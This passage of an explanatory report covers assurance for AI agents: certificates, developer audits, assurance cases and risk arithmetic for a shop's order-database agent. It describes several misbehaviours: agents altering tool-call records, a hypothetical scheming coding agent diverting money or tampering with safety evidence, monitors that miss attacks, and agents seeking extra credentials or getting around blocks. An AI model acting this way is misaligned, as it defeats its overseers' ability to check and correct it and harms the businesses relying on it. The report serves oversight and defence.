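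In tests on three sets of agent runs, the rules detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many misses occurred because the approval or other evidence was buried in ordinary conversation. When the harness recorded this information in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8%, and the false alarm rate per run rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

If the shop agent handled 3,650 harmless incidents a year, the rules would wrongly flag about 270 of them as violations. The bond wouldn't discourage claims on these incidents, because the verifier would uphold them. At $5,000 per claim, payouts would cost the vendor $1.35 million a year, so it would need much more precise rules or much smaller payouts.

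The scheme also assumes that the vendor installs the recording software correctly and that the agent can't tamper with it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An agent that could alter the harness's own record in this way would defeat the verifier.

Even with accurate records, the proposal works more like a performance bond than ordinary insurance, because the vendor pays claims from its own money and doesn't share the risk. The payout is the same whether the purge loses two payments or 2,000, and the $50,000 reserve covers only ten claims, so later ones have to wait. The proposal gives the vendor a reason to keep its promise, but the shop would still need other cover for a large loss.

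### Audits of AI developers

An auditor can also examine the company that develops the model. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made voluntary commitments in a White House accord. They have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to hire auditors before anyone knows the exact audit criteria.

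This kind of audit could show the shop whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but the auditor wouldn't see the shop's credentials, backups or staging copy. AIUC likewise says that certificates and audits of a provider give a bank useful background but can't show that the bank has configured its own agent properly.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

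A simple certificate would have recorded only that METR agreed. Its reason for agreeing is more informative, because it relied on the model's limited capability, and that argument weakens as models become more capable. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to unpublished evidence is a strong reason to want outside audits, though readers then have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't check.

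The review assessed the risk of catastrophic harm, so the shop shouldn't treat it as evidence about whether the agent will delete orders or restart the wrong server.

### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate describes the agent at the time of the check. If a vendor replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, an agent that takes 200 actions a day could take about 18,000 actions before the next test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

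Cancelling the whole certificate after every change would be simple, but vendors might delay security fixes to keep their certificates, and they would have to repeat checks that the change couldn't have affected.

AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment after any material change, meaning one that could alter the risk or the effectiveness of a control. Its examples include a new model version, prompt, tool, permission or type of memory. If the change takes the agent outside its approved envelope, the company should revisit its decision before expanding the agent's use. This is sensible, but the vendor would often decide whether a change was material, and it has an incentive to avoid paying for another test.

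A stricter rule would remove that choice when the model changes. The part of the certificate on the agent's behaviour would lapse as soon as the model version changed, and return once the new version passed the same tests. The parts on backups, permissions and staff procedures would stay valid until those arrangements changed. Vendors could avoid most gaps in certification by testing a new version before they switch to it.

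The trust certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose covers only one version, so buyers would need a way to see which version is running. A TRACE record could help them check that the vendor is still using the certified one. If the vendor rents a hosted model, its contract with the model's developer should require notice of changes.

The certifier also has to enforce the expiry date. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised yearly reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public it did them. A public register that automatically marks a certificate as suspended when a test is overdue would make missed reviews harder to hide.

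## Combining the evidence into one argument for access

Even an up-to-date certificate covers only part of the shop owner's decision. Tests, permissions, monitoring, backups and audit trails each cover another part, and the owner needs an argument that shows whether together they justify access. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) concludes that research on monitoring mostly describes individual safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulations and audit evidence. Engineers in older safety-critical fields make this connection with an assurance case.

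### Parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. The top claim has to be limited to an operational envelope, because no evidence could settle whether an agent is "safe" in general.

The case also includes the reasons the evidence is enough and the assumptions behind the argument. For example, if the shop uses last night's restore as evidence that its backups work, it assumes that tonight's backup will be as good.

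A defeater is a stated reason the argument might fail. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives an example from an assurance case for a small drone. The claim is that the drone has enough charge to complete its mission, and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. This is an undercutting defeater, since the drone might still have enough charge but the reading no longer proves it. A rebutting defeater would be evidence against the claim itself, such as a flight that ended early with a flat battery.

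According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the people responsible for a case can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to overcome it, or accept it as a remaining doubt. The case is incomplete until they have done one of these for every defeater.

Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation as the most used graphical form. This notation shows claims as rectangles, reasoning as parallelograms and evidence as circles, with a hollow diamond under any part that still needs work. Another notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, has similar elements with plainer names.

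The method comes from industries where accidents kill people. Regulators there once relied mainly on detailed rules such as construction codes, but after several disasters some began to require operators to argue that their own systems were safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) traces the term "safety case", which means an assurance case about safety, to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

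The traditional method of building a safety case doesn't fit AI systems well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes. The agent's vendor can change the model, so the shop has to tie its case to one version of the agent and should rest as much of the argument as possible on things the shop controls.

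### A safety case for a coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products.

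The draft divides this allowance among three possible sources of harm: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, where the agent covertly pursues a goal the company didn't intend. The draft works out only the scheming part and leaves malice and mistakes to separate cases. This limits its value to the shop, because most documented losses from agents came from mistakes.

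A scheming agent could cause harm through the code it writes for the robots, or by acting on RobotCorp's own systems, for example by diverting money to buy computing power, changing a contract, or tampering with the evidence about its own safety. The draft gives the first pathway a limit of 1 in 40,000, which leaves none of the allowance for scheming to the second. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet set the allocations.

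For the robots' code, the draft argues that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, that physical limits on the robots would prevent harm from bad code, and that oversight would catch such code before it entered the product. The oversight argument assumes an adversary that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the whole review process. Its main controls are:

- An automatic gate blocks code that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement.
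- Several checking tools with different blind spots run where the agent can't alter them.
- Software examines the agent's whole history of changes for harm split across several of them.
- Two people review safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation.
- If a check confirms scheming, RobotCorp suspends the agent and removes its code from every build.

After any change to the model, harness or permissions, the agent may only propose code until it passes the tests again.

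An earlier version of the argument relied on the assumption, taken from Google DeepMind's own safety case, that oversight which works on human employees would also work on an AI. Barrett and colleagues withdrew that assumption because no measurement could show whether it was true. They replaced it with a measurable claim about the share of planted harmful changes that the controls catch.

The draft lists 18 defeaters. Eleven challenge the claim that the agent can't scheme, a claim Barrett and colleagues expect to drop. Two of the most serious remaining defeaters would also apply to the shop: the agent may act faster than anyone can respond, and the controls may share a failure mode. The 1 in 10,000 target is also open to challenge, because the draft doesn't explain where the number came from.

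The case doesn't support deployment, because the evidence for every oversight control is still marked "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues instead changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for more work on the controls. The draft helps answer it by specifying what the company would have to build and measure before deploying the agent. But they didn't compare the cost of this work with its benefit, so the case for further investment is also incomplete.

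RobotCorp also couldn't reuse DeepMind's case as is, because it covered Google's internal use of the model under Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't have. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, listing the conditions a customer must meet. Until developers do this, a customer has to treat the model as a component supplied without a safety manual.

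### A ledger of evidence from traces

RobotCorp's draft specifies the evidence it needs, but a company that already has many test results and logs has to work out which claims they prove. Huang (2026) proposes a ledger for this in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*. Each entry names a system, a requirement and the standard of proof. The standard may be that the requirement holds on every run, that it held on a particular set of tests, or that the risk of a violation is below a stated limit. The ledger marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

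Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer service agent, adding one method of checking at a time.

| Method added | Total runs flagged |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | 231 |
| Written rules | 391 |
| A check that the agent's information supported its action | 401 |
| A monitor trained to predict failures | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for $2. This broke none of the written rules, but the check on the agent's information caught it.

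One rule prohibited restoring a phone line after its contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes. When Huang replayed the recordings through a gate that refuses such restorations, the gate rejected all 30.

The ledger therefore lists this prohibition as established for the agent with the gate and unmet for the agent without it. Other evidence about one agent doesn't carry over to the other. Nobody ran the agent with the gate in place, so what it would do after a refusal is unknown. The guarantee also covers only what the contract record shows, which may be out of date.

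The ledger leaves a lot unproved. The 49 runs that no method flagged may still contain violations that none of the methods looked for. Seven of the 20 rules are established, but only for these recordings, and the ledger doesn't address the overall risk that the agent will break the policy in live use. Even a rule with no violations in all 456 runs supports only the claim that violations occur less than 2.6% of the time, because the runs consist of 114 tasks run four times each. The ledger also omits requirements that nobody wrote down.

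Two methods that agree may also amount to one piece of evidence. Because the monitor was trained on the benchmark's scores, its agreement with the benchmark is not separate confirmation. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that failed the benchmark but none of the 30 contract violations.

### The shop agent's case

Suppose the shop wants its agent to run database statements without asking. It can't make a convincing case for all statements, because a mistaken deletion could destroy too much and no practical track record would be long enough. It can try to make a narrower case for letting the agent change the status of orders left stuck by an outage, for example from "awaiting payment" to "paid". An engineer would still be needed to delete rows, change amounts or alter tables.

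The top claim might be that the current version of the agent can change order statuses unattended for the next three months, with an expected loss of fewer than 50 unrecoverable orders a year.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of assurance | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can change only statuses, for at most 100 orders in any 24 hours, and can't reach the backups | A nightly script attempts everything the agent shouldn't be able to do on a copy of the live system | Restricted permissions | The agent finds another credential |
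| It attempts harm at most once in 4,000 actions | Hazard tests, shadow mode and a record of approved proposals | Testing and staged authority | Live work contains more hazards than the shop estimated |
| The checking layer stops at least 70% of harmful attempts | Planted harmful statements, including several forms of each | Runtime enforcement | A statement has the right form but names the wrong orders |
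| Staff notice a wrong change within a day | Planted errors, and a daily comparison of the agent's log with the database's own | Audit trail | The damage looks like ordinary cancellations |
| Recovery works in at least 95% of the cases the checking layer misses | Restores onto a spare server after simulated mistakes | Recovery testing | One fault damages both the data and the backups |
| The running agent is the version the shop tested | Fingerprints of the harness, prompt and tools, and notice from the vendor of model changes | Release records and attestation | The vendor changes the model without notice |

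These sub-claims form one argument because an unrecoverable loss can occur only if the agent attempts something harmful, the checking layer misses it, and recovery fails. The permissions and the daily check limit the size of each loss. The database itself should enforce the 100-order limit so that the limit still holds if the checking layer breaks down.

The evidence is strongest for the limits on the credential, which engineers can test directly, and weakest for the rate of harmful attempts, which rests on an estimate of how often live work contains hazards. A certificate from the vendor might add a little support for that rate. An insurance policy would pay for some losses but wouldn't make them less likely.

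### The combined calculation

The shop can multiply the rates to estimate how often it would suffer a loss it can't recover from:

unrecovered losses a year = actions a year × rate of harmful attempts × share missed × share of missed cases where recovery fails

The rates here are illustrative, including the figure of one harmful attempt in 4,000 actions, which comes from the earlier example of testing with hazards. With a checking layer that misses 30% of attempts and recovery that fails in 5% of missed cases:

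73,000 × 1/4,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 ≈ 0.27

The agent would attempt about 18 harmful actions a year, and the checking layer would miss between five and six of them. The shop would suffer an unrecovered loss about once every 3.7 years, or a 24% chance in any one year. At 100 orders each, these losses would average 27 orders a year, so the top claim would hold.

Now suppose one credential reaches both the data and the backups, much as a single token gave access to PocketOS's whole hosting account. The mistake that damages the data may then destroy the backups as well. If recovery fails half the time:

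73,000 × 1/4,000 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 2.7

Losses become ten times as frequent, even though the agent and the checking layer are as good as before. Each loss could also be far larger, because a credential that can delete backups can probably change much more than 100 order statuses. The same permissions mistake would have removed both the limit on damage and the means of repairing it.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the shop measures each one on the cases that get past the earlier layers. Sixty successful restores in a row would suggest that ordinary recovery fails less than 5% of the time. But mistakes a checking layer misses are probably less obvious than average, so staff may take longer to notice them. By then the shop may have overwritten its last good backup.

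A small number of such cases would defeat the top claim. If 10% of missed cases stay hidden until recovery is impossible, and recovery fails in 5% of the rest, then 14.5% of missed cases are not recovered. The shop would then have 0.79 unrecovered losses a year, or 79 orders if each loss affects 100. Damage that nobody noticed for weeks could affect many more.

The shop should therefore look for shared causes before it pays for a better monitor. Halving the share of attempts that the checking layer misses would halve the losses, while giving the backups a separate credential would cut them by 90%. For each pair of layers, engineers can ask what single event would disable both, such as a stolen administrator password, a closed cloud account, or a wrong table name that someone copied from the rule into its test.

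Adding risks is safer than multiplying them. Huang shows that upper limits on different kinds of violation can be added without assuming the violations are independent, as long as the limits all apply to the same system in the same conditions. The shop could therefore add its limit for lost orders to a separate limit for mistaken refunds, if it expressed both in dollars.

The result is only as reliable as its inputs. Measured miss rates for learned monitors range from 6% in ScopeJudge to 81% in a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode. With the other inputs unchanged, those rates would give from 0.05 to 0.74 unrecovered losses a year, and the top claim would fail at the upper end.

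Some researchers also calculate a level of confidence in the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. The shop would do better to publish the range and say which number it trusts least.

### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they may collect evidence for the top claim and overlook evidence against it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000.

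*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, is quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* as calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and saying it had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that the aircraft's manufacturers had written the safety case without the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. The case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that caused the fire. Haddon-Cave described military safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies", because the people writing them argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.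 The shop could easily make the same mistake with its agent after a year without incidents.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also lists confirmation bias among the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticisms. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

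*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that Leveson identified real limits of safety cases but didn't show that they don't work, and gave too much weight to the Nimrod. It agrees that rigorous evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate the equipment a major role in writing them. For the shop, those people are the on-call engineers.

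Defeaters are one way to counter the bias, because they make looking for weaknesses part of the job. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for updating the method, calls for a systematic search for defeaters and a record of how the case responds to each. But authors who believe in their system may list only the defeaters they can answer. Language models can suggest others, as *CoDefeater* found. However, *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2025) reports that two safety experts agreed little on the quality of the defeaters a model had produced.

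Independent review is a stronger answer. In regulated industries, the developer prepares the case and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. The shop has no such authority to turn to, so it could ask an engineer from another team or an outside specialist to review the case, and reward them for finding faults. Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers and found them helpful, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. Models newer than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, may do better. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent could still miss the same problems the agent misses.

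The shop can also test its reviewers by planting an error in the safety case and checking whether the decision-maker finds it. Barrett and colleagues designed this test but haven't tried it. For the shop, the planted error might be a backup account that the agent's credential can open.

Live data can correct a case that was too optimistic at the start. Dykstra recommends that cases for agents track delegated authority, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that would invalidate the argument. At 0.27 unrecovered losses a year, the shop might see none for several years, so it has to check each rate separately rather than wait for losses to show that its case is wrong. If the illustrative rates are right, the checking layer should block about one harmful attempt a month, and four or more in only about 2% of months. A month with four or more is therefore a good reason to suspect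 that the agent attempts harm more often than the case assumes.

### Accepting the risk and withdrawing access

The owner of the order system should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because that person is responsible for lost orders and can switch the agent off. The engineers who built the agent shouldn't make this decision, since they have an interest in seeing it used, and neither should the vendor, which would bear little of the loss. If a failure could threaten the whole business, the shop's directors should decide. Customers bear some of the risk without having agreed to it, so the shop should also decide in advance how to compensate them.

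The owner has to understand the case well enough to disagree with it. The Nimrod safety case was handed over and signed off during a PowerPoint session. Barrett and colleagues instead propose testing the decision-maker's understanding by changing one fact and asking them to predict the consequences. The shop's owner should be able to explain, without help, why a shared credential makes losses ten times as frequent. The acceptance should name the agent's version, list the defeaters that remain open, and expire after three months.

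The owner should also agree beforehand which findings would end or reduce the agent's access.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent's credential can reach the backups or perform another forbidden operation | Revoke the credential at once, and check what the agent did with it |
| The agent looks for another credential or tries to get around a block | Return it to read-only access for every task |
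| A test restore fails | Stop unattended changes until restores work again |
| Staff discover a harmful change that the checking layer missed | Require approval for status changes, then recalculate the risk |
| The checking layer blocks four or more harmful attempts in a month | Require approval until engineers find the reason |
| The model, prompt, tools or permissions change | Require approval until the agent passes the relevant tests again |
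| The acceptance expires without a review | Require approval until the owner signs a new one |

A script should make these changes wherever possible, because staff may hesitate to switch off an agent they rely on. The owner should then decide whether to restore access, based on a revised case that explains what went wrong and which sub-claim it affected.
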